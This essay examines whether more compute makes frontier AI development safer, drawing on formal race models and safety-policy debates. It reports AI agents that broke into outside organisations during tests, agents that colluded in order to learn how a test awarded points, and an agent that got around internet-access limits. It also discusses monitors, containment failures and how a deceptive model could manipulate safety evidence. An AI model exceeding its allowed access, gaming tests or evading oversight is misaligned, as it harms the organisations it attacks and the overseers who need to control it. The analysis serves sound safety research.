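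Amodei described the six-week delay as a precaution, not a response to a particular danger. No clause about competitors seems to have required it. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written summary of a Financial Times report, states that Anthropic had activated part of its policy earlier that month, so the policy may have influenced the delay.

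The delay was voluntary. Anthropic's shares initially rose on the news, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. One day's trading is weak evidence against the idea that shareholders always demand speed. Amodei also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. In the same passage he ruled out a general halt, arguing partly that authoritarian states must not build AI first, as KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports.

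OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra in September after its researchers raised safety concerns, including unauthorised behaviour by the model. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) reported that the company had also paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. A second training pause followed in September. These decisions show that a leading developer will sometimes give up time and revenue for safety. However, the training pauses came after OpenAI's systems had got past the limits meant to contain them.

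### Systems that reached the outside world

In 2026, four leading developers disclosed that their AI systems had broken into real organisations.

| Developer | Outside organisations | Circumstances | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models | Cybersecurity test | 21 July |
| Anthropic | Three organisations | Misconfigured cybersecurity tests | 30 July |
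| Meta | One company | Cybersecurity test that gave the model internet access by mistake | 5 August |
| Google | Three companies | Cybersecurity test in May | 18 September |

Most of these details come from KTVU. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) adds that Anthropic's tests were misconfigured. In this kind of cybersecurity test, a developer asks a model to attack computer systems to learn how dangerous the model could be. The developer may also remove some of the model's usual safeguards, since Anthropic acknowledges that safety testing sometimes requires adjusting them.

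The incidents are a poor guide to how often an ordinary customer's AI assistant would break into something, because the models had instructions to attack and, in at least two of the four cases, a human mistake helped them reach a real target. But people have to configure every containment system, and a limit that fails when an engineer makes a mistake provides weak protection.

The Hugging Face case is also hard to explain as a model attacking the wrong address. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, 2026). About 700 joined the attack, and their main motive seems to have been to find out how the test awarded points, a goal nobody had given them.

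On 20 September, an OpenAI agent got around limits on its internet access during a training run and consulted an outside chatbot, according to *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026). This was much less serious than a break-in, but it happened closer to normal operation and shows that agents can cross a boundary outside cybersecurity tests too.

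Nobody knows how complete the list is. Anthropic found its cases by reviewing 141,000 past test runs, and Google disclosed its break-ins four months after they happened, when the Wall Street Journal asked about them. The research lab Transluce also found that AI agents had tried to hack a Canadian government website. Their tactics resembled those of OpenAI's agents, but Transluce could not confidently say whose agents they were.

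None of these incidents came near a catastrophe, but they show that containment at the leading companies was unreliable in 2026, even with systems far less capable than those the companies hope to build.

### Why scale strains containment

A developer with more compute can run more agents, which gives containment more chances to fail. Suppose, for illustration, that one run in 100,000 escapes its limits. The developer should then expect 1.4 escapes in 141,000 runs and 100 in 10 million. To keep the expected number at 1.4 with 10 million runs, it would have to make each run about 70 times less likely to escape its limits.

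Supervision gets harder as well. By the earlier estimate, 1% of OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2025 could run about 87,000 copies of a model, each writing 10 tokens a second. If a token is about three quarters of a word, the copies would write some 650,000 words a second. Keeping up would take about 157,000 people reading 250 words a minute without a break, so developers have to rely mostly on other AI systems to read the output.

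Much of the danger may also arise before a model reaches any customer. A misaligned model that helps build AI, as Claude already does at Anthropic, could interfere with the training of its successor or with the evidence people use to judge whether it is safe. A ban on public release would not prevent this. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic considers catastrophic harm from misaligned models more likely to arise from its own use of them than from outside use. The new 14-day wait addresses internal use directly, but only briefly.

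Anthropic checks some of this internal work afterwards and blocks some actions before they take effect. Checking afterwards takes fewer resources and interferes less, and it works well when people can undo the damage. It offers little protection against a quick, irreversible act, such as sending a model's weights to an outside computer.

A developer could cut its agents off from outside systems completely, but that would remove much of their value. A programming agent needs outside software, a research agent needs current papers, and an agent that manages a customer's orders needs access to real accounts. Each connection is both useful and dangerous because it lets the agent affect things outside the developer's computers. Developers can approve connections one by one, but the number of approvals grows with the number of agents and tasks.

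Containment also has to keep people from stealing the weights. In 2025, Anthropic did not require its ASL-3 security to stop sophisticated insiders, because it judged that theft by so few people would add little to the risks of models at that level. That reasoning weakens as models improve. For more dangerous models, Anthropic recommends security strong enough to resist even well-resourced attackers, but only as a standard for the whole industry.

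### Compute can pay for protection too

More chips also allow a developer to do more monitoring, and monitoring an agent can take much less compute than running it. Suppose the agent is the invented model from earlier, in the case where it reads nine tokens for every one it writes. A monitor with a tenth as many parameters reads only what the agent writes. For each token written, the agent processes ten tokens, while the monitor processes one, using a tenth as much compute per token. The monitor then uses 1% as much compute as the agent. If it also reads everything the agent reads, it uses 10%.

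AI can also help test safeguards. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company built an internal system at least as good at defeating the company's safeguards against chemical and biological weapons as all the participants in its reward programme for outside testers. It met this goal in October 2026, having expected to need until January 2027. If developers can use compute to find weaknesses faster than outsiders do, they can repair more of them before anyone exploits them.

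The cost of chips is therefore a weak argument against close monitoring. Accuracy is a bigger problem. If 87,000 agents each take one action a minute, they take about 125 million a day. A monitor that wrongly flags one action in 10,000 would raise about 12,500 false alarms daily. A less sensitive monitor would raise fewer false alarms but miss more real problems, and adding a second monitor would help little if it made the same mistakes as the first.

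These limits matter most if a model is deceptive. Anthropic warns that AI systems may eventually do much of the research behind risk assessments, and could manipulate the evidence. Its *Risk Report* considers it very unlikely that a model has unknown, severe misalignment that affects its behaviour in all settings. But if a model did, Anthropic thinks its other safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. The report also lists the possibility that dangerous abilities and tendencies change suddenly with scale. If they did, monitoring that worked on one model could fail on the next.

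### How far extra safety compute goes in Gan's model

Gan models how much a developer could gain by moving compute into safety research. The model follows one developer through a takeoff, from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at almost all cognitive work. At full speed this takes 18 months, and the developer's compute doubles every six months. The developer uses 50% of its compute for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers.

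Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, S, that makes every later model less dangerous. At any moment,

hazard = (state risk + step risk × pace of progress) × e^(−S).

State risk is the monthly danger of having a model of a given capability in use, since each extra month gives it more chances to act against its developers. Step risk is the danger of advancing to a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. Faster progress means more of these steps each month, so the formula multiplies step risk by the pace of progress. Safety knowledge (S) reduces both risks, and the hazard halves whenever S rises by 0.69.

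Slowing down does not automatically make development safer, because state risk accumulates with time while the risk from the steps stays the same. In an invented example, state risk is 0.02 a month and all the steps together add 0.10. Finishing in 10 months gives a total hazard of (0.02 × 10) + 0.10 = 0.30, and finishing in 20 months gives (0.02 × 20) + 0.10 = 0.50. The slower path is safer only if the developer uses the extra time to learn enough to cut the 0.50 total by more than 40%.

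In Gan's main scenario, a full-speed takeoff has a 75% chance of catastrophe, which corresponds to a total hazard, H, of about 1.39. Gan then moves compute from customers to safety research and keeps the compute for capability research unchanged, so every advance still arrives on its original date. Customers may lose at most 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received during the takeoff, or about two months' worth.

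If the shares stayed constant, this limit would allow safety research 14.8% of the compute, nearly three times its original share. Moving more compute to safety early works better, because early knowledge protects against more of the later danger. With that timing, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51% in the first scenario and from 25% to 14% in the second. The extra safety compute cuts the hazard H by about half in both, from 1.39 to 0.71 and from 0.29 to 0.15.

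It does not remove more because compute for safety research has diminishing returns in the model. Half of the original rate of learning needs no dedicated compute, and the other half grows with the square root of safety's share. With a constant share of 14.8%, learning proceeds at

0.5 + 0.5 × √(14.8 ÷ 5) = 1.36

times the original rate. Nearly tripling the compute makes learning only 36% faster. By the end of the 18 months, the hazard would be about 43% lower than under the original split, and the reduction would be smaller at every earlier point. Spending the compute early improves on this, but the developer still meets some danger before it has learned much. No finite amount of knowledge brings the hazard to zero.

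Taking compute from capability research as well would improve the result by less than one percentage point at this cost to customers. A longer delay could improve it more. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) considers a developer that first puts all its compute into safety research and then repeats the original path of development, reaching every advance at most a year late. The chance of catastrophe falls to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of their services over five years.

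All these results depend on how much safety research reduces the hazard, which nobody has measured. Gan takes the 75% from an example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and interprets another of the group's figures to mean that a 12-month pause at the start would reduce the chance to 40%. That would lower H from 1.39 to 0.51, which implies that ordinary safety research halves the hazard roughly every eight months. At that rate, six weeks of safety research before any further advance would make later development about 11% less hazardous. For the 25% scenario, Gan assumes that a pause reduces H in the same proportion, so the similar results in the two scenarios don't confirm each other.

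If safety research were half as productive, the extra compute in the constant-share case would lower the final hazard by about 24% instead of 43%. The model also assumes that knowledge from weaker models protects equally well against stronger ones, which would be false if more capable models went wrong in new ways. It further assumes that the danger ends when the takeoff does, which would be false if the finished systems were hard to control.

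Gan counts only the loss of human control to misaligned AI as a catastrophe. In the model, the developer has no interests of its own and divides its compute exactly as a regulator requires. Its rivals appear only as a 12-month limit on delay and do not respond to its actions. The remaining 51% is therefore the risk when one developer complies fully and its rivals do not react. Gan studies competing developers in a separate model.

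## Does more compute make racing developers more or less careful?

A developer with rivals has to weigh caution against the chance that a less careful one will overtake it. Several formal models of this choice reach different conclusions about the effect of extra compute, mainly because they make different assumptions about how much a developer gives up for safety and whether safety gets harder to achieve as AI improves.

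### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a simple model of a race on which much of the later work builds. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, a random number between 0 and an upper limit, μ. Each team also chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins.

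Only the safety level s chosen by the winner affects the outcome. At s = 0.7, the winner has a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of causing a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If the winner succeeds, each loser gets 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams. At e = 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

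Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All n teams then choose the same safety level and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, so it gains ε × s × e/μ. But it also becomes more likely to cause a disaster if it wins, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost, at

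s = μ ÷ (e × n),

or at total safety if this comes to more than 1. With μ = 2 and e = 1, two teams are completely safe. Five teams choose s = 0.4, which gives a 60% chance of disaster. A team in a crowded race is less likely to win, so it is less likely to suffer from its own lack of precautions, but cutting corners improves its chances as much as before.

Information usually makes matters worse. These are the chances of disaster with μ = 2, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas:

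| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

A team that knows only its own capability takes more risks if it is weak. When all capabilities are public, the winner's safety depends on its lead over the second team. Suppose e = 1 and the leader is ahead by 0.4. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the second team could overtake it by choosing one just below 0.1. It would do so because losing is worth nothing to it, and even a small chance of success is better. The leader therefore lowers its safety to 0.4, where the second team could not get ahead even with no precautions. In general, the winner's safety is its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1.

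More teams can occasionally make the race safer. If each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters much more than corner-cutting, only weak teams take risks, and they rarely win. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to 1.3%, because the winner is less likely to be weak.

This model has no separate variable for compute, but chips could reasonably count towards capability. Their effect then depends on who gets them. In a public race with e = 1, a leader at 1.6 and a second team at 1.2, the chance of disaster is 60%. Chips that add 0.3 to the second team's capability raise it to 90%, while giving the same chips to the leader lowers it to 30%. If both teams get them, the chance stays at 60%. But if more compute doubled both capabilities, the lead would also double and the chance would fall to 20%. In this model, a general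 increase in compute therefore leaves the risk unchanged or lowers it, whereas compute that helps a trailing team catch up raises it.

Enmity is easier to change than capability. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, added an agreement under which the winner gives away part of any extremely large profits, which leaves the teams less to fight over. If the winner gives away half and the teams regard money going to good causes as 20% as bad as a disaster, enmity of 1 falls to an effective 0.5 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.56. A leader 0.4 ahead can then raise its safety from 0.4 to 0.72. Bova and colleagues found that teams have the most reason to sign when the race is most dangerous. They also acknowledge that a winner might become powerful enough to disrupt enforcement in court.

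### Buying safety with the same chips

Armstrong and colleagues' teams can become safer only by slowing down. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, let developers buy safety. Each developer buys compute at a price and divides it between performance and safety:

p = B × X_p^β

s = A × X_s^α × p^(−θ)

Here p is the performance of the developer's AI, and X_p and X_s are the amounts of compute the developer uses for performance and safety. B and A measure how productive that compute is. The exponents β and α measure how strongly results respond to more compute, so at 0.5 a developer needs four times the compute to double the result. Theta (θ) measures how much harder safety gets as performance improves. At θ = 1, doubling performance halves s unless the developer uses more compute for safety. At θ = 0, performance has no effect on safety, and a negative θ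 means better systems are easier to make safe.

In this model, s is the odds of avoiding a disaster. If s is 9, avoiding a disaster is nine times as likely as causing one, which is a 90% chance of safety.

A developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance. If one developer's performance is 3 and its rival's is 1, the first wins 75% of the time. The winner receives a prize worth 1 if there is no disaster, and each developer loses d if there is one. In the main version of the model, any developer can cause a disaster, whether or not it wins, but in a second version only the winner can.

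No simple formula gives the developers' best choices, so Jensen and colleagues had a computer adjust each developer's spending in turn until neither could do better by changing its own. They then checked each claim at many combinations of parameters. The claims held in those tests but have not been proven.

The main claim concerns two identical developers. Cheaper compute lowers the chance of a safe outcome if θ is greater than α/β, and raises it if θ is smaller. To see why, put the formula for performance into the one for safety:

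s = (A ÷ B^θ) × X_s^α × X_p^(−θβ).

If a developer multiplies its spending on both safety and performance by c, its odds of safety are multiplied by c^(α − θβ). The odds fall with more spending when θβ is larger than α, because the added performance creates danger faster than the added safety work removes it.

Suppose α and β are both 0.5, so the dividing line is at θ = 1, and a developer starts with a 90% chance of safety, or odds of 9 to 1. Doubling both uses of compute multiplies those odds by 2^(0.5 − 0.5θ). The odds rise to about 10.7 to 1 at θ = 0.5 and fall to about 7.6 to 1 at θ = 1.5.

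| Increase in both uses of compute | θ = 0.5 | θ = 1 | θ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 91.5% | 90% | 88.3% |
| Tenfold | 94.1% | 90% | 83.5% |
| Hundredfold | 96.6% | 90% | 74.0% |

The effect of one doubling is small, but compute has been growing much faster than that. The risk also accumulates across developers. If two developers can each cause a disaster independently, the chance that both avoid one starts at 81%. After one doubling of compute, it rises to 83.6% at θ = 0.5 and falls to 78.0% at θ = 1.5.

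The table shows only returns to scale, because it assumes that developers keep dividing their compute in the same way. In the full race, they would reconsider that split. The simplest case has two identical developers with independent risks, and a disaster harms them only through the loss of the prize (d = 0). If the price of compute halves, each developer buys about twice as much. At θ = 1.5, each raises the share of its compute used for safety from 22% to 24%, and its chance of safety falls to 89.1%, compared with 88.3% if the split stayed fixed. At θ = 0.5, each cuts that share from 18% to 16%, and its chance of safety rises to 91.0%, compared with 91.5% under a fixed split. Extra safety is worth more to a developer whose systems are more dangerous, so in this case the developers' choices weaken the effect of scale without reversing it.

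A developer can prevent the decline at θ = 1.5 by giving safety a much larger share of its compute. Suppose it uses 10% of its compute for safety and then increases its performance compute eightfold. To keep the same odds, it needs 8^1.5, or about 23, times as much safety compute, which would be 24% of the new total. At θ = 0.5, it needs less than three times as much, and safety's share could fall to about 4%. A constant percentage for safety may therefore be far too little or more than enough, depending on θ.

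### Giving one developer cheaper compute

Governments and cloud companies can also charge developers different prices for compute. Jensen and colleagues found that, contrary to intuition, helping the most careful developer often fails to make the race safer.

In the model, a large enough subsidy to any one developer makes the race safer, provided that developers lose something in a disaster. As the subsidized developer's price approaches zero, the chance of a safe outcome approaches 100%, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can win easily while spending heavily on safety. But a smaller subsidy can make the race more dangerous unless θ is low. The result also depends on the prize having a fixed size. A developer that wanted the best possible AI for its own sake would keep spending on performance even without serious rivals. The model also leaves out the political dangers of a world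 with one unchallenged developer.

The effect of a moderate subsidy depends on which developer receives it. Jensen and colleagues considered a developer that got twice as much performance from its compute as its rival did, and let one or the other buy chips at half price. When safety gets moderately harder with performance, subsidising the stronger developer is best, because a bigger lead eases some of the competitive pressure on it. When safety gets harder still, it is better to give no subsidy. When θ is low and either developer could cause a disaster, subsidising the weaker one is better than subsidising the stronger one, since a large gap would push the weaker developer to cut corners on safety.

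They also considered developers with different beliefs about safety. In one example, a cautious developer correctly believes that A, the productivity of safety spending, is 10, while its rival believes A is higher and so expects safety to be cheaper than it is. If only the winner can cause a disaster and the rival is overconfident enough, subsidising the cautious developer is better than subsidising the rival. If their beliefs differ only a little, subsidising the overconfident one can be better. Subsidising a developer that is only somewhat more cautious often reduces safety outright. When either developer could cause a disaster, even a very large difference in beliefs doesn't guarantee that the cautious one should get the subsidy.

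A developer can also be cautious in the sense that it expects to lose more from a disaster. Here too, subsidising the less worried developer is often safer. If the worried developer gets cheap chips, its rival cuts back on safety to keep up, and the worried developer's own safety spending may not make up for that. If the less worried developer gets them, it gains a lead that lets it put more into safety, while its worried rival is reluctant to take more risk in response. However, if safety spending is ten times as productive and performance spending half as productive, subsidising the worried developer is better when θ is high.

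These results are a serious objection to reducing risk by giving chips to whichever company seems slightly more responsible. They are less of an objection to giving chips to a developer that cares only about safety, because every developer in the model wants to win and values safety as a way to keep the prize and avoid the harm of a disaster.

### More developers, and a race that nobody wants

Jensen and colleagues assume a fixed set of developers, but cheaper compute could attract new ones. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues study what happens when more firms share a fixed total of resources. In their model, each firm divides its resources between speed, which makes it more likely to reach AGI first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely. With more firms, a larger share of the total goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

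Giving every firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but it lowers the chance that AGI proves catastrophic only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, it raises the chance. According to UChicago Harris, fewer firms can use additional resources to make AI both safer and more capable. Economist Wioletta Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain.

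"Safer" here means safer once AGI arrives, which is different from safer over the next ten years. Suppose extra compute lowers the chance of catastrophe from AGI from 20% to 18% but raises the chance of AGI within ten years from 50% to 80%. The chance of a catastrophe within ten years then rises from 10% (0.5 × 0.20) to 14.4% (0.8 × 0.18). People who think AGI will arrive eventually will care more about the drop from 20% to 18%. The rise from 10% to 14.4% will matter more to those who expect extra years to bring better safety methods or a decision not to build AGI.

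The critical number is also the point above which achieving AGI has a negative expected value for the firms themselves. They keep racing anyway, which can be rational. In an invented example, AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it safely and nothing to the others, while a catastrophe is worth −100 to every firm. If the chance of catastrophe is 60%, the winner expects (0.4 × 100) − (0.6 × 100) = −20, and a firm that loses to someone else expects −60. Every firm would prefer that nobody built AGI, which would leave them all at 0, but if somebody is going to build it anyway, each firm would rather be the winner. This could explain why some company leaders warn of disaster, ask for regulation and keep building.

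A worse catastrophe would not stop the firms from racing. If it made each firm lose 1,000 instead of 100, the winner's expected payoff would be −560 and a loser's would be −600, so winning would still be better by 40. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* applies similar reasoning to the timing of deployment. It also cites a finding by the economists Growiec and Prettner that people become more impatient as existential risk rises, and so invest less in reducing it.

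The cancellation holds only if the chance of catastrophe is the same whoever wins. In Jensen and colleagues' model, a developer can lower that chance by spending on safety, so it has reason to spend more if a catastrophe would do more harm. Fear of a catastrophe may therefore make developers more careful while they race, even if it doesn't persuade any of them to drop out.

Economists also disagree about how the number of competitors matters. In a model by Polborn (2025), two competitors are enough to create the danger, and additional ones make everyone less reckless. The most reckless competitor alone determines which levels of activity are possible in equilibrium. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, found that a first-mover advantage can lead firms to release AI too early, especially when their technologies are similar. But firms may also wait too long, to learn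 for free from their rivals' experiments.

The case for fewer developers is therefore weaker than it appears from Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model alone. It is strongest when being first is worth a great deal and firms learn little from one another's mistakes. Many people in the industry believe the first condition holds for AGI. The second is less clear, because companies can learn from a rival's contained failure but perhaps not from a catastrophe.

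If θ is low, cheaper compute makes each existing developer safer, but it may also attract enough new developers to make the race as a whole more dangerous. Expensive compute keeps small companies out, though some can enter by renting chips.

### Which assumptions fit AI development?

Developers use the same chips for much of their safety work as for their capability research, as Jensen and colleagues assume, but safety research also needs people and good ideas. If those are the main limit, α is small and the dividing line, α/β, is low. With β at 0.5 and α at only 0.1, cheaper compute would reduce safety whenever θ was above 0.2, which means safety would have to get only slightly harder as AI improved. If AI systems learn to do safety research well, compute can replace some of the people, and α will rise. The effect of compute on safety could therefore change during the race, perhaps when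 AI begins to do most research.

θ may be high because more capable systems are harder to supervise and can do more damage when they escape their limits. But customers want reliable products. Jensen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which few people would buy if they were unsafe. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that fierce competition should lead to considerable investment in preventing many types of accident, and notes that safety spending is hard to separate from spending on product quality.

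That argument applies to mistakes that customers notice. The same work also argues that AI companies neglect the research needed to prevent rare catastrophes, and cites reports of leading firms rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities. These claims could both be true. If a chatbot gave fewer wrong answers every year, that would suggest a low or negative θ for everyday errors, but would reveal little about θ for a loss of control. Fewer customer complaints are therefore weak evidence that the race as a whole is getting safer.

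Jensen and colleagues cite a little direct evidence. In experiments from 2021 and 2022, results on some AI safety benchmarks improved with compute according to a power law, the kind of formula the model uses. In one experiment, AI models trained to be helpful and AI models trained to be harmless improved at similar rates as they grew. This supports the view that α is not much smaller than β, at least for harmful answers from chatbots. But the experiments did not measure θ for catastrophes, and they used AI models much weaker than today's.

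A developer could in principle measure this better by training models of several sizes, applying several amounts of safety compute to each, and recording how often the models broke their limits in realistic tests. It wouldn't need to measure β separately, because the direction of the effect depends on whether α is larger than the product θβ. For example, if four times the safety compute doubled the odds of good behaviour, α would be 0.5. If four times the performance compute, with safety compute unchanged, cut the odds to a third, θβ would be about 0.79. Doubling both kinds of compute would then multiply the odds by 2^(0.5 − 0.79), or about 0.82, so more compute would make models less safe unless the developer gave safety a larger share.

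Such tests would have to use minor misbehaviour as a substitute for catastrophe. If a model behaved well only because it recognised the test, the measured θ would be too low. The formula also assumes that safety changes smoothly with scale, but Anthropic thinks dangerous abilities could appear suddenly. Measurements on smaller models could then show that extra compute improves safety, even if it stops doing so at a larger scale.

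Developers' reactions to one another need separate evidence. All these models assume that developers calculate their best choices correctly, and most also assume that they know how strong their rivals are. The laboratory experiment on hurrying supports the idea that players who are behind take more risk, but it did not vary how much compute the players had or what they had to give up for safety. Records of how companies changed their safety spending after a rival announced a large data centre would be more useful, because they would show whether the companies put their own next chips into speed or safety, which no experiment on AI models can show.

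## Should a careful developer join the race or hold back?

Anthropic's founders had no such records when they faced this question. They joined the race, and their company became one of the world's largest users of AI compute. Amodei defended that choice in two essays in the autumn of 2026 and conceded part of the main objection to it.

### The case for building

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that if careful people refuse to build AI, they either deprive humanity of its benefits or leave AI to authoritarian powers. He also thinks that building it too fast is reckless. Anthropic therefore tried to show that a company can build carefully and still succeed commercially, so that its competitors would compete on safety too, which he calls a "race to the top".

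Amodei's November essay describes how this is supposed to work. Other companies can adopt Anthropic's safety techniques once it publishes them, and its published risk analyses help the public oversee the industry. Good practices also attract staff. Amodei asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. After a few of these conversations, he writes, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. He also expects carefully built AI to be one of the best defences against AI that others build carelessly.

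This strategy needs a lot of compute, because Amodei thinks a company has more influence over the others when it leads. He accepts that the strategy partly works from further back, and that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

Safe Superintelligence Inc., which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, announced at its launch that safe superintelligence would be its only product. It planned to advance capabilities as fast as it could while keeping safety ahead, and hoped to escape short-term commercial pressure by having nothing to sell in the meantime. That plan removes the pressure from customers but not from rivals, who may hurry if they think the company could build superintelligence first. It also gives up part of Amodei's mechanism, since a company without products can't win customers with its safety record.

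### Have careful developers sped up the others?

thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is running two races at once and draws other companies into both. If its safety standards were high enough, dragging everyone towards them might justify the extra speed. He considers them woefully inadequate, and points out that by Amodei's own account a company could raise standards from second place.

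Nobody can observe what OpenAI or Google would have done without Anthropic, so the evidence is thin. The most direct example is from 2022. After word spread that Anthropic was developing a chatbot, OpenAI's leaders decided to launch ChatGPT within weeks, Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in *The Atlantic* the following year. If their report is right, a careful developer hastened the start of the commercial race before it had released anything. But OpenAI was reacting to an expected product, so the example doesn't show how rivals react to purchases of compute.

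More recent events are ambiguous. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November 2026, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary on Amodei's second essay. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in the same month. These companies all had customers to win and would probably have released new models anyway.

Some evidence also supports the race to the top. In September, Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Evaluators cost little and need not slow a company down, so rivals could copy a practice like this and still match Anthropic's speed.

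### When two firms will pace each other

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government forcing them to. In their model, each firm continually chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and its capability is its total progress so far. The capability frontier is the higher of the two firms' capabilities. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or society's preparedness, rises at a constant speed, g, between 0 and 1.

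There is no danger while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, both firms face the same hazard, which may grow with the distance, and a disaster permanently ends the profits of both. A pause doesn't remove the danger at once, because existing models stay dangerous until the threshold catches up. Before any disaster, a firm's profit at each moment is

e^(α × own capability − β × rival's capability),

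where α is larger than β, so both firms gain if they advance together.

With invented values of α = 0.6, β = 0.4 and g = 0.5, the firms' profits grow at a rate of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 a year if both race. If both pace along the threshold, they advance at half speed and their profits grow at 0.1 a year. Racing therefore adds 0.1 a year to their growth rate but exposes them to the hazard. If the hazard is constant whenever the frontier is above the threshold, racing is better for both only if the hazard is below 0.1 a year.

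The calculation is different for a firm whose rival will race regardless. Dropping from full speed to half speed reduces the firm's own growth by 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 a year and does not slow its rival. A leader in this position gains from slowing only if the hazard is above 0.3.

| Hazard per year above the threshold | What can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | Racing, but not lasting pacing |
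| 0.1 to 0.3 | Either racing or pacing |
| Above 0.3 | Pacing, but not permanent racing |

In equilibrium, neither firm can gain by changing only its own strategy. The general cut-offs are (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α. The table applies to strategies that depend only on the current capabilities and threshold. If the hazard grows with distance, Fudenberg and Koh replace it with the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold equally profitable.

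In the middle range, both firms would be better off pacing, but each will race if it expects the other to. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which a firm with a small lead tries pacing against a rival that is committed to racing. The leader earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races immediately, so the failed attempt costs it only about 1.5% of its expected profits. If the rival is willing to pace, the leader waits at the threshold, the follower catches up, and both continue safely. A developer with a lead might therefore benefit from trying to slow down even if it doubts that its rival will do the same, although the loss could be much larger in other cases.

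The pacing strategy works only if the leader gives up its lead, which it will do only if safety is not too far behind. When the safety threshold is far below the frontier, both firms race even under this strategy, because waiting would sacrifice too much growth and expose them to danger in the meantime. This matters for proposals to slow down after capabilities have already outrun safety.

Faster safety progress makes pacing easier. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8 in the invented example, the cut-offs fall from 0.1 and 0.3 to 0.04 and 0.12. But firms in the model can't make the threshold rise faster by using compute for safety, so we can't use it to tell whether a careful developer's research would help. The only harm from a disaster in the model is lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that cared about the harm to society would pace more readily.

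### Why hidden models make restraint harder

Companies often have internal AI systems that are more capable than the ones they have released. In a second version of the model, a firm's rival sees its progress only after a fixed delay. The firm can then race in secret, and by the time its rival notices, it has a lead the rival can't close.

With the same invented values and a discount rate of 0.3 a year, pacing can last at a hazard of 0.12 only if the delay is about six months or less. At a hazard of 0.2, the delay can be up to about 2.9 years. Pacing can last with a delay of any length if the hazard is above the upper cut-off, but cannot last with even a short delay if the hazard is below the lower one.

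Evaluators inside each company could shorten the delay, provided that rivals learn what they find. Safe Superintelligence's original plan to release nothing before its final product would lengthen it. Elon Musk, whose company xAI is also a frontier developer, said that research was unlikely to slow down but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India. That might prevent some misuse, but it would also lengthen the delay, because rivals would see less of what each company has.

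Fudenberg and Koh assume that a hidden model causes no danger until its release. Anthropic, however, considers internal use the more likely source of catastrophe, so secret racing could be dangerous well before anyone detects it.

### Three developers in Gan's model

Gan adds rivals to the takeoff model discussed earlier. Three identical developers each choose a fixed share of their compute for capability research, spend 5% on safety research, and use the rest to serve customers. A catastrophe at any developer ruins all three. If there is no catastrophe, each keeps its ordinary business, and one also wins a prize worth three times as much as that business. Each month of head start multiplies a developer's odds of beating a rival by about 1.08, so a one-year lead multiplies them by 2.5.

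The developers accept a month's delay only if it lowers the cumulative hazard enough. If they decide together, the hazard must fall by at least 0.0025 to make up for receiving their profits a month later. The prize doesn't affect a joint decision, because one of them will win it anyway.

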